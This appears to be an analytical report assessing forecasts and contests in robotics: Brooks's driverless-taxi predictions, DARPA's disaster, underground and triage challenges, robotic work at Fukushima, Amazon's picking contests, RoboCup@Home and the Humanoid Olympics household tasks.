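His latest scoring is in a post from the summer of 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, by Brooks. These are his main predictions about driverless taxis, with his own score beside the result if remote help is allowed:

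| Prediction | Date | Brooks's score | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points | NET 2021 | Correct | Arguably wrong by under three months, if the suburbs of Phoenix count |
| Service over larger areas in ten major cities | NET 2025 | Correct | Correct; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Correct, called early | Probably correct |
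| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major city | NET 2032 | Not yet scored | Wrong by about eight years |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, by 2031 | First date correct, called early; second "in grave danger" | Not affected |

The answer depends on whether a car with remote help counts as driverless. Brooks says that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no human control inputs after being told where to go. By that definition, Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised. Brooks calls such cases "hemming and hawing", his category for technology that seems to have arrived but still relies on people whom the companies do not mention.

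Brooks's critics call this moving the goalposts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Gwern dismissed the criticisms of Waymo as "absurd to the point of dishonesty", and sashank_1509 predicted that Brooks would not concede even if Waymo proved that people stepped in only once in 1,000 miles. A year later, in the thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed to official reports of about 10,000 miles between disengagements. Someone replied that this figure leaves out remote advice, because a disengagement means a return to manual control. The reply was right, and the later California count of one stop every 200 miles falls between what the two sides had assumed.

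The best evidence for the critics comes from Brooks himself. In the summer of 2026 he said he would relax his standard for the 50-city prediction and accept "Waymo style services". This did not put the prediction at risk, because Waymo was far short of 50 cities. He did not apply the relaxed standard to the 2032 prediction, which would have failed under it. In January 2025 he had commented on that prediction that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date.

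Brooks can partly defend his 2032 prediction. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explains that he meant a service that can do what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do. The prediction was about *arbitrary* locations, and he still finds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. He could therefore call the service incomplete without mentioning remote help. But that is a much smaller shortcoming than most readers would expect from a date of 2032.

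Another complaint is that "no earlier than" predictions are too easy. As rexreed wrote in the 2025 discussion, a prediction that flying cars will not be widespread before 2025 remains true if they arrive in 2060. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so a long list of successes cannot show that Brooks judged the dates well. Denzel replied that Brooks was responding to executives who were promising driverless cars within a few years. Betting against those dates in 2018 did carry some risk, and Brooks was right about most of them. His "by" dates are a harder test, and he admits he was too hopeful about cities banning human drivers.

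His 50-city prediction looks safe, but less so than he suggests. He reasoned that Waymo would be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and would then need five times as many within a year. It was in 14 by September, so it needs about three and a half times as many by the end of 2027. The count also depends on how cities are defined. The 100 biggest US cities include several in the same metropolitan area, such as San Francisco and San Jose, both of which Waymo serves.

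In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that over the following ten years Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that the key measure will be how often people have to intervene. Waymo's rate of remote-assistance stops in California was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

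## Did DARPA's contests for disaster and underground robots lead to robots that do that work?

DARPA's contests have led to robots that can search a staged disaster by themselves, but not to robots that can do the physical work that follows. At the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, people remotely operate cranes and a long mechanical arm to remove fuel. These machines look nothing like the humanoids in DARPA's 2015 contest, although the Fukushima accident prompted that contest.

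### A contest modelled on a real accident

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima plant. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings. IEEE Spectrum reports that DARPA organised the Robotics Challenge in response, hoping to advance disaster robotics. Engineers design power stations for people, with stairs, door handles and valves within reach, so a robot that replaces a worker there has to be able to use all of these.

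Control Design's *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2015) quotes a closing statement that presented the contest as the start of an era in which robots and people would work together to limit the harm from disasters. The statement is an aspiration with no deadline, so it cannot be late, but by 2026 it is fair to ask whether the kind of robot it describes exists.

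Asia Research News lists three stages: a simulated round in June 2013, trials in Florida that December, and finals in California in June 2015. TRACLabs, a team that developed only software, came fourth of 22 in the first round and so won the use of an Atlas, a hydraulic humanoid made by Boston Dynamics.

In the finals, each team had an hour for eight tasks, worth one point each. According to KAIST, the South Korean university that won, the robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. The eighth task was a surprise, such as pushing a button.

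Robohub compares the finals with the trials eighteen months earlier:

| | Trials, December 2013 | Finals, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams competing | 16 | 23 |
| Power | Through a cable | Carried on board |
| Link to the operators | Constant | Degraded for much of the run |
| Teams that scored any points | 13 | 19 |
| Teams with more than half the points | 3 | 10 |

The share of teams with more than half the points rose from 19 per cent in the trials to 43 per cent in the finals. This suggests rapid progress, because conditions were harder in the finals, although some of the tasks had become easier. For example, the finals had stairs instead of the ladder used in the trials.

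According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight tasks DARPA originally proposed was still intact by the finals. Teams could place the robot in its vehicle before the clock started, and all but one of the vehicles were modified to help robots drive or get out. There was no rubble between the vehicle and the door. DARPA had warned that it might change the rules until the end, so the teams had no reason to feel cheated. But anyone who treats the original tasks as the goal should record that goal as "changed before it fell due".

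### How much the operators did

DARPA weakened the radio link to imitate a disaster and force the robots to do more on their own. One 9,600-bit-per-second channel stayed open throughout. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte photograph takes almost a minute and a half to arrive, so nobody could steer a robot by live video while the faster link was down.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from many of the teams for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* and found that no robot was fully autonomous, even within a single task, and that none was fully teleoperated. KAIST's account therefore overstates the robots' independence when it describes them as operating "without communication from their engineers".

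To turn a valve, a typical team's operator first marked it in an image from the robot. The robot's software then calculated the valve's exact position and size from camera and laser data, and carried out a movement the team had prepared for that kind of valve. The software also kept the robot balanced and planned its footsteps, which operators could usually adjust. If everything went well, the operator often only had to mark the target.

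Most teams had prepared only one plan for each task, because they knew in advance what kind of door handle or valve to expect. Atkeson and colleagues describe a higher level of autonomy that might have been possible but that no robot in the finals had. An operator would tell the robot to turn valve 204, and the robot would find the valve on a map and choose a suitable method.

Some teams relied much more on people. According to The Robot Report, nine people controlled the robot of fourth-placed NimbRo during different tasks. One of them wore a virtual-reality headset. The second-placed team let an operator take over whenever the robot seemed stuck.

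### Why so many robots failed

Three teams completed all eight tasks. Carnegie Mellon University gives their times as 44 minutes 28 seconds for KAIST, 50 minutes 26 seconds for the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, and 55 minutes 15 seconds for its own team. KAIST won $2 million.

The public mostly saw the robots fall. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of the falls had 1.4 million views within a month. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one robot that fell while getting out of its vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, and another that its team removed on a stretcher. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

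Operator error was the most important cause of failure. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Time pressure contributed to these errors, but Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. The contest changed their minds about whether the robots or the operators were the problem. They came to think it was the operators, though operators were also responsible for much of what the robots did well.

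In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) also found that teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors.

The robots were also very sensitive to small changes. KAIST had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm. Several teams built copies of the course for practice but still missed software faults. The Atlas used by Atkeson's team ran for hours, or at most days, before a part failed.

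No robot held the handrail on the stairs or leaned on a wall for support, as a person would on difficult ground. Each new contact changes the forces on a robot's body. The control software of the time handled such changes badly, so most teams programmed their robots to touch as little as possible.

Atkeson's own team, WPI-CMU, avoided falls by concentrating on early warnings. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and stopped the robot if it was about to push itself over. In one run, the robot nearly pushed itself over while using the drill, but it froze and the operator moved it back to a safe position. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues credit this approach with keeping the robot upright without physical intervention.

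Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP performed well enough on both days to have been useful in a real disaster. Their own robot was among those they judged, so this deserves some caution. KAIST's robot won without making their list, which was possible because a team could win with one very good run. They also concluded that no robot in the contest, including theirs, could have coped with Fukushima.

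### The winner's wheels

KAIST's robot, DRC-HUBO, had legs with wheels at the knees. It could stand to walk or reach something high, and kneel to roll. A kneeling robot is much harder to tip over because its weight is lower and rests on more points. Rolling across a flat floor also avoids the hardest part of walking, balancing on one foot while the other moves.

The rules made this design more useful by letting robots choose between crossing tilted concrete blocks and getting through loose debris. Wheeled robots, including DRC-HUBO, chose the debris. The two-legged robots that got that far all chose the blocks, because they tended to get stuck if they shuffled through debris and took too long if they picked it up. DRC-HUBO still had to climb the stairs on its feet but had to do little other walking.

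This was good engineering, and DARPA had not required robots to walk. The win is better evidence that wheels work on flat floors with light debris than that humanoids had learned to walk well. It could easily be misread, because the winner was a humanoid and many people saw the finals as a test of humanoids. Atkeson and colleagues considered it an open question which mix of wheels, tracks and legs would suit the rubble of a collapsed building.

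DARPA's next contest provided a partial answer. The final course was underground and had mud, fallen rocks and stairs, which Communications of the ACM describes as especially difficult for wheeled robots. The winning team mainly used four-legged robots.

### Finding things underground

The Subterranean Challenge ran from 2018 to 2021 and covered tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA SubT Challenge* reports that DARPA used a coal mine and an unfinished nuclear power plant for the early rounds. DARPA ran the cave round as a simulation because of the pandemic. The final, in September 2021, combined all three environments in a huge cavern in Louisville, Kentucky.

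Robots had to explore an unknown course and report what was in it, rather than turn valves or use tools. DARPA had hidden 40 objects there, including backpacks, mobile phones, mannequins that stood in for survivors, and rooms filled with gas. A team scored a point for correctly naming the type of object and reporting its location to within 5 metres. Each team had an hour and a limited number of reports, and a wrong guess used one up.

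Satellite navigation does not work underground, so a robot must track its position using its own movements and what it sees. If it overestimates every distance by 1 per cent, its position will be off by 5 metres after 500 metres, and it may score nothing for reporting an object there. Thick walls also block radio, so a robot may have to explore out of contact and come back to deliver its findings.

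The eight teams in the final scored 23, 23, 18, 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2 (DARPA, 2021). CERBERUS, an international team, tied for first with a team from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. According to Robohub, CSIRO had reported its last object slightly later, so CERBERUS took the $2 million first prize and CSIRO received $1 million. The tiebreak is weak evidence that CERBERUS had the better robots, especially as CSIRO had won the preliminary round.

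DARPA also ran a contest in simulation, in which the team Coordinated Robotics came third with 212 points, 11 behind the winner. In the real cavern, its robots found two objects. The team had funded itself, while DARPA had funded the six teams that finished above it there. Good exploration software was evidently not enough without robots that could get through the course.

Timothy Chung, who managed the contest, said it had "helped to significantly advance" the tools for such work. He gave Communications of the ACM one modest example, software that brightens images taken in the dark, which people had begun to use elsewhere. He also expected researchers to spend years learning from the mistakes in the final. These are an organiser's impressions, and they cannot be checked against the scores because DARPA built a new course for each round.

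The number of operators is stronger evidence of progress. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* describes one supervisor in charge of a group of walking and flying robots. In 2015, NimbRo used nine people for one robot. The comparison is not fair, because searching requires less help than handling objects, but one person could not have steered all of CERBERUS's robots at once.

The best teams found only 23 of the 40 objects. In a real search, robots with that success rate could miss many survivors, but they could also find some whom rescuers could not have reached. Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare* describes one of CERBERUS's robots repeatedly walking into a hanging wall, which gave way a little each time and swung back.

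### From finding people to assessing them

The DARPA Triage Challenge ended in November 2026. *Triage* means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. Drones and ground robots had to find injured people, played by actors and mannequins, and also judge their condition from a distance.

In 2025 the robots worked in smoke and darkness on courses modelled on an aircraft crash and a night ambush. Teams earned points for each part of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong reports. According to DARPA, the team DART scored 728 points in total, ahead of RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, with 630. DART scored 536 in one scenario but only 192 in the other, where it came fourth, so the better run alone would have made its system seem far more reliable than it was.

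Coordinated Robotics placed third but received the $300,000 first prize because teams with DARPA funding could not win money that year (DARPA, 2025). The team, which had found two objects in Louisville four years earlier, beat several funded teams.

The 2026 final had stricter rules on autonomy. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, robots first had 15 minutes to find casualties, with more points for finding them sooner and a penalty for false alarms. In further tests they classified casualties within five minutes, identified injuries and measured heart and breathing rates. Teams had to pass these tests at full autonomy to qualify for the last stage, in which the robots worked with human medics. In that stage, operators could take some control, but a team earned 15 extra points if its robots ran autonomously at least 60 per cent of the time.

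RoboScout overtook DART to win the $1.5 million first prize on 13 November 2026, according to *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, which Herschbach (2026) wrote for the winners' university. A team from Delhi Technological University won $300,000 for technical capability, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of people and machines. The scoring does not support so strong a claim, because it measures how well medics and robots did together. Estimating the robots' contribution would require the same medics to face similar casualties without robots.

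A rehearsal in Virginia earlier that year better shows how the robots might help. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs searched it for ten minutes before the medics went in, and sent the casualties' positions and likely injuries to the medics' tablets. In a real accident, medics could use this information on the way to decide whom to treat first.

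The Air Force Research Laboratory is in talks with the team about a similar system for places where chemicals might injure the medics too. A contract would mean the team had found a customer soon after the contest, but the system would still have to be developed before it could be deployed.

### Fukushima in 2026

Fifteen years after the accident, workers at Fukushima regularly use robots that people control. The largest current job is emptying the No. 2 reactor's storage pool, which held 615 fuel assemblies, 587 of them spent and highly radioactive. UA.News' *126 fuel assemblies removed from Fukushima No. 1 reactor No. 2* reports that three remote-controlled cranes move each assembly into a transport container in under an hour. The operators rehearsed many times with dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight.

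The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had removed 126 assemblies when it paused on 19 October to inspect the equipment and make space elsewhere. It plans to resume in spring 2027 and finish by the end of March 2029. The first 126 took a little over four months. At that rate, the remaining 489 would take about seventeen months, leaving roughly seven months for further pauses.

Melted fuel is much harder to remove. On 2 October 2026 TEPCO began pushing a remote-controlled arm into the No. 2 reactor's containment vessel. Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports that the arm is up to 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes, and that TEPCO had postponed its use four times. The arm replaces a fishing-rod-like device that had much less freedom of movement.

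According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), the arm must first clear its path by cutting rails and cables with high-pressure water, and it will take pictures and measurements that engineers need to design further equipment. TEPCO hopes to collect several grams of melted fuel in 2027. Its two previous attempts produced about 0.9 grams. Soha's *Nhật Bản vừa phải đưa một cánh tay robot 22 mét* puts the total in the three reactors at about 880 tonnes, so TEPCO has removed roughly a billionth of it.

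Suzuki (2026), in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, reports that wreckage from the explosion still covers the upper floors of the No. 1 reactor building. TEPCO has to clear it before it can reach the 392 spent fuel assemblies in the pool there, and is relying on a new crane to do so. The plant also needs somewhere to store all the radioactive waste, a problem that a better robot would not solve.

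Fukushima alone is not a fair test of whether the Robotics Challenge succeeded. DARPA designed the contest around the first hours of an accident, when nobody has had time to prepare and communications may be down. TEPCO has had years to cut openings, build special machines and train operators. With that much preparation, a humanoid is probably a poor choice, and there is less reason to risk letting a robot act autonomously. Only a new accident would properly test whether robots are ready for the emergency DARPA had in mind.

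### The 2015 tasks, eleven years later

Robots are now much better at driving and climbing stairs, two of the tasks from DARPA's 2015 contest, but people still control much of the work that robots do with their hands and tools.

| Task in 2015 | A comparable ability in 2026 | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a vehicle | Taxis carry passengers in US cities; armies test supply vehicles | The vehicle; Waymo's taxis sometimes get remote advice |
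| Open a door | Four-legged robots with an arm can open ordinary doors | Often shared: a person points out the door and the robot opens it |
| Turn a valve | Humanoids shut valves in a firefighting contest in Beijing | Varies; some teams had equipment for remote control |
| Cut through a wall | The Fukushima arm is designed to cut rails and cables | People, from a distance |
| Climb stairs | Four-legged robots climb stairs in buildings and industrial plants | The robot places its own feet; a person may choose the route |

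Driving has advanced furthest, but the companies that succeeded put the sensors and computers into the vehicle instead of seating a humanoid at the wheel, as DARPA's contest did. *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes an off-road demonstration in Texas in October 2025 in which a large unmanned vehicle used an explosive charge to clear a lane through a minefield.

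Such vehicles might also carry the wounded, which can take four soldiers per casualty. The US Army tested machines from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*, the Army may pay for up to six prototypes at up to $2 million each. Evaluators had seen some systems that could not handle the terrain and others that were unstable because they were too top-heavy.

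The closest recent equivalent of the 2015 finals took place in August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Robots had 30 minutes at a real fire station to identify two hazardous substances, find and shut three valves of different types, and put out a fire with an extinguisher. Three of the 12 teams that competed on the Sunday finished (Sun, 2026, *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*).

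The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the three finishers of 2015, but the robots failed for familiar reasons. Rain and changing light disrupted robots that had worked in the laboratory. One of the successful robots needed two attempts to aim its extinguisher, and a robot from the Tiangong team completed only one of the three tasks. An official from the games said many simulations of real operations "may still be at an early stage". Some of the humanoids had wheels instead of feet, a design choice similar to KAIST's.

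Recovery from falls has improved more clearly. In 2015 IEEE Spectrum suggested a new challenge in which a humanoid would fall on a hard surface and get up without serious damage. Soccer humanoids now routinely get up after falls, though on artificial turf. Recovery is harder for a full-sized robot that falls on broken concrete while holding a power tool.

DARPA's choice of later contests may partly explain why robots have improved more at searching than at physical work. Atkeson and colleagues predicted dramatic improvements if DARPA repeated the Robotics Challenge, as it had repeated its driving contests. DARPA instead held the Subterranean and Triage challenges, which focused on finding and assessing things, and robots got better at both. Nobody can know whether a second Robotics Challenge would have led to as much progress in turning valves and using drills, which is harder because the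 robot must control its contact with objects as well as perceive them.

Eleven years is not yet an unusually long wait for a humanoid robot that does disaster work. Driverless taxis took almost thirteen years after the Urban Challenge to open to the public, even though they had an enormous market to attract investment. Disasters are rare, every site is different, and few customers would pay for a robot that sits idle most of the time.

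Humanoid makers can find larger markets in factories, where carmakers have tried using the robots to move parts. That work is done on flat floors, with familiar objects and staff nearby to help, so success there would be weak evidence that the robots could work in rubble. Military customers are at an earlier stage. In October 2026 the US Army was still using a competition to explore what humanoids might be good for, according to *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026).

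## How have contests in picking, housework, flight and Moon landing fared?

No team had landed a robot on the Moon when the Google Lunar XPRIZE expired in March 2018, more than five years after its original deadline. Household robots have progressed faster than expected. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson announced a set of household tasks called the "Humanoid Olympics", and robots completed most of them about a year sooner than he expected. Three other contests either had no target date or have until 2050.

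| Contest | Goal | Date | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's picking contests, 2015–2017 | Pick mixed goods from warehouse storage | None | The 2017 winner picked all 9 items in its final order | Amazon has used a robot for similar work at two sites since 2025 |
| RoboCup@Home, since 2006 | Do all household chores | 2050 | Not yet due; progress in handling objects had stalled by 2017 | The league continues |
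| Humanoid Olympics, 2025 | Fifteen household tasks | Mostly within 18 months | Robots completed 12 in about three months, one under easier conditions | Holson set harder tasks |
| International Aerial Robotics Competition, since 1991 | A series of missions for flying robots | None | Teams completed six of the first seven missions | A harder mission each time |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–2018 | Land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send video | First 2012, finally March 2018 | Nobody won | A private company landed in 2024 |

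### Amazon's picking contests

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose wheeled robots carry whole shelving units to warehouse workers. A person still had to find the right item and take it off the shelf. In 2015 Amazon launched a contest to encourage research on robots that could do this.

*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest in which a fully autonomous robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items from a Kiva shelf. The shelf held 25 products, including biscuits, paperback books and a wire-mesh pencil cup that most sensors could not detect. The robot scored 10 to 20 points for each correct item, depending on how many others were in the same bin, and lost 12 for removing a wrong one.

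The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. The third-placed team picked three, and about half of the 26 teams scored nothing. One team's robot had looked promising in practice runs but wound its vacuum hose around its arm. Another team taped an umbrella to its robot to keep out the overhead light. Correll and colleagues estimated that a person doing a harder version of the task could sort about 400 items an hour with very few errors. The best robot managed about 30, with a failure rate of 16 per cent.

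| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 26 | 16 | 16 |
| Items in storage for the picking task | 25 | 50 | 32 |
| Teams with no points in picking | About half | 4 | 3 |
| Overall winner's picking | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 9 |

The 2016 winners did much better at putting items onto the shelf than at taking them off. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) reports that their robot stowed 11 of 12 items in just over seven minutes but needed almost fifteen to pick 9 of 12. It tied for first place in picking and won because it had made its first pick 37 seconds sooner. When stowing, a robot can take whatever lies on top of the crate and push it into a bin, but when picking, it has to retrieve a specific item that may be behind several others.

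The Delft robot recognised objects almost perfectly. It mainly struggled to find a way to reach them without touching anything else, because its software treated every contact as a collision to avoid. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that handling objects requires contact with the surroundings. Most teams in DARPA's 2015 contest had also avoided contact.

Some of the scores in 2016 owed more to the rules than to the robots' grip. The other leading teams put the crate under the shelf and used a board as a ramp, so anything the robot dropped slid into the crate. This was sensible engineering, and a warehouse could use a ramp too.

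For 2017 Amazon made the contest harder by withholding half of the items until shortly before each run, when teams had 30 minutes with them, and easier by letting teams design their own storage. Most replaced the shelf with open boxes that a gripper could reach into from above. Colling, Dziedzitz and colleagues (2018), in *Progress in Autonomous Picking as Demonstrated by the Amazon Robotic Challenge*, calculate that the best teams' average time per pick fell from over 77 seconds in 2015 to under 29 seconds in 2017. They attribute this mainly to faster recognition by neural networks, though the boxes must have helped. A pick every 29 seconds is about 124 an hour, still less than a third of the human rate.

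The overall winner in 2017 was not especially fast. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) report in *Cartman* that their low-cost robot stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all 9 in 27 minutes, or about 70 seconds per item. It failed with 2 of the 25 items, or 8 per cent, half the failure rate of the 2015 winner. The tasks were too different to measure progress fairly, but an 8 per cent failure rate would still be far too high for a warehouse that ships millions of items.

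The 2017 contest was the last. Amazon's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia wins Grand Championship* (2017) puts that year's prizes at $270,000. Some researchers had already complained that the company was steering publicly funded laboratories towards its own problems at little cost to itself. Amazon never set a date or a score that would count as success, so ending the contest doesn't show that it considered the problem solved or hopeless. Trade journalist Frank Tobe took a middle view in the title of his report, *Amazon Picking Challenge winners half ready for deployment* (2017).

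### Picking in Amazon's warehouses in 2026

Amazon has more than a million robots, but most of the models it uses do easier work than the contest required. According to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), some carry shelves, and two kinds of robot arm lift or stack parcels. A parcel is easier to handle than a loose item because it usually has flat sides that a suction cup can hold. Another arm, Sparrow, handles individual products from storage containers.

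The closest match to the contest is Vulcan, an arm with force sensors that let it feel what it touches. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that it picks and stows items in the top and bottom rows of Amazon's mobile shelves. Vulcan has worked in Hamburg and in Spokane, Washington, since 2025, and Amazon plans to use it more widely in 2027. The deployment lag from the last contest is about eight years if this limited use counts, or more than nine years and still growing if robots must do most of the picking.

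Amazon does not appear to publish the share of items that robots pick. afn.by's *Компания Amazon запустила миллионного робота и анонсировала ИИ-модель DeepFleet* cites a Wall Street Journal report that robots help in some way with 75 per cent of Amazon's deliveries. That figure is higher than the share robots pick, because it includes orders for which a robot only brought the shelf to a worker. Amazon still employs more than 1.5 million people.

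Amazon stopped work on at least one newer robot, Blue Jay, after about six months. It had been testing the robot in South Carolina. TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026) reports that a spokesman said Blue Jay had been a prototype from the start, which the original announcement had not made clear. Amazon will use the technology in other projects.

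Correll and colleagues predicted that companies could automate this kind of warehouse work with "existing or near-future technologies", and sooner than many other jobs, but they gave no date. Ten years later, warehouses use picking robots, but "near future" was too optimistic if they meant automating most of the work.

### RoboCup@Home: solving tasks or chasing points?

RoboCup started a league for household robots, RoboCup@Home, in 2006. It aims to develop robots that can do all domestic chores by 2050, the same deadline as RoboCup's soccer goal. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019), in *RoboCup@Home*, reviewed the league's first eleven years, a quarter of the time available. They had competed and refereed in it since 2007.

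They warned against comparing scores directly, because the tests change every year and referees judge differently. They looked instead at what robots had become able to do, and whether a score reflected a real attempt at the task or "just point-chasing". In 2007 a robot drove in a straight line to a box with a marker on it and tried to pick it up. By 2013 another could open a bottle of beer and hand it to the league's founder. After 2014 the league stopped awarding points for moving between rooms, because robots had become good enough at it.

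The best team's share of the available points nevertheless fell sharply in tests of handling objects:

| Type of test | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around, following and guiding | 23.5% | 62.0% and 66.0% | 72.5% |
| Handling objects | 42.5% | 26.3% | 6.0% and 5.1% |
| Understanding speech | 86.7% | 86.7% | 72.5% |

Harder tests probably explain part of the fall, but so does the teams' strategy. In 2017 the robots had to put away groceries, and hardly any team tried to move a single object. When the task was to set a table, every team chose the objects that were easiest to grip and left the cutlery alone. Chasing points this way is reasonable in a contest, but it makes the scores weak evidence of whether a robot could have managed the cutlery.

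Robots in the same league had done more impressive things years earlier. At the 2011 final, one helped a person carry a table and poured pancake mixture during an open demonstration, in which the team chooses the task and prepares the scene. When the league turned several such demonstrations into standard tests, few teams attempted them. Referees suspected that the demonstrations had depended on last-minute adjustments, which a standard test does not allow.

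Matamoros and colleagues concluded that the league had achieved "less than expected ten years ago" and that progress in handling objects might have stalled in 2013. They saw no easy remedy, because teams lose interest if the tests get harder too quickly, and robots stop improving if the tests get harder too slowly. They suggested a long-term plan, with detailed steps for the first few years, that the organisers would adjust to the teams' performance. They also listed chores that people wanted robots to do but the league had not yet tackled, such as wiping windows, washing dishes and folding clothes.

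### The Humanoid Olympics

Robots did some version of all three chores in late 2025. Holson had been disappointed by that year's World Humanoid Robot Games, where robots kickboxed, because he thought people mainly wanted robots to do their chores. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he set five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and filmed himself doing the tasks. To win, a team had to send him an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task autonomously in at most ten times his own time.

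Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two and the silver and gold ones over the next six months, though the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. In his original post, he was less optimistic about one task, hanging up a dress shirt, which he estimated was 3 to 10 years away.

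This was the position when he published a second set of tasks a few months later:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: open | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: open |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
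| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: done | Use a dog poop bag: done | Peel an orange without a tool: open |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

The first medal went to the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which had come second in DARPA's 2015 contest. Its robot got through the door with the round knob in 18 seconds. Most of the other successes came from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models to control robots. Scientific American credits it with 11 of the 15 tasks, but Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) supports a count of 10. The eleventh is presumably peeling an orange, which its robot did with a metal tool and the company did not count as a success. For the key task, its robot picked the key up from a table, but Holson had wanted it to sort out a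 bunch of keys in its hand, so the strict version has yet to be done.

The company's robots learned by imitation. People controlled a robot remotely as it repeated the task, usually for less than nine hours in total, and the company used the recordings to adapt a model already trained on many other robot tasks. When it adapted a model without that training, the robot failed at every task. The earlier robot training was evidently essential, and it may explain why so little new data was enough.

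Holson had designed the tasks around abilities he thought the robots lacked. He assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a robot to feel forces, which few robots could do. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, but cameras close to their fingers showed how the rubber fingertips, the knife and the bread bent under pressure. Holson's forecast was too cautious because he overestimated how much the missing sense of touch mattered.

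### One good video and a working household robot

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only 52 per cent of attempts on average. If every attempt had this chance of success, independently of the others, a team that filmed five attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.48⁵), while a household that gave the robot five chores would have a 4 per cent chance of having all five done right (0.52⁵). Holson's contest required only one good video, so its results do not distinguish a robot that usually works from one that works half the time. The company says it did not try to make these robots as reliable as possible.

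The conditions were also easier than in RoboCup@Home, where a robot has to perform at a set time in an apartment that its team did not arrange. A video filmed on a company's own premises is more like the league's open demonstrations. Comparing a 6 per cent score on a grocery task in 2017 to a robot cleaning a frying pan in 2025 therefore exaggerates the progress, though the league's robots could not have done many of these tasks under any conditions.

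Some readers complained that the robots had waved a sponge around without cleaning much. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his second set of tasks, Holson responded by asking robots to wipe up a large ketchup spill without leaving any residue. The new tasks also include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. But he dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, because he couldn't get companies to comply.

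Such work is still difficult for robots when others set the time and place. At the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026, robots broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). That month, the Australian robotics professor Jonathan Roberts said a humanoid that could make a cup of tea in your own kitchen was "science fiction".

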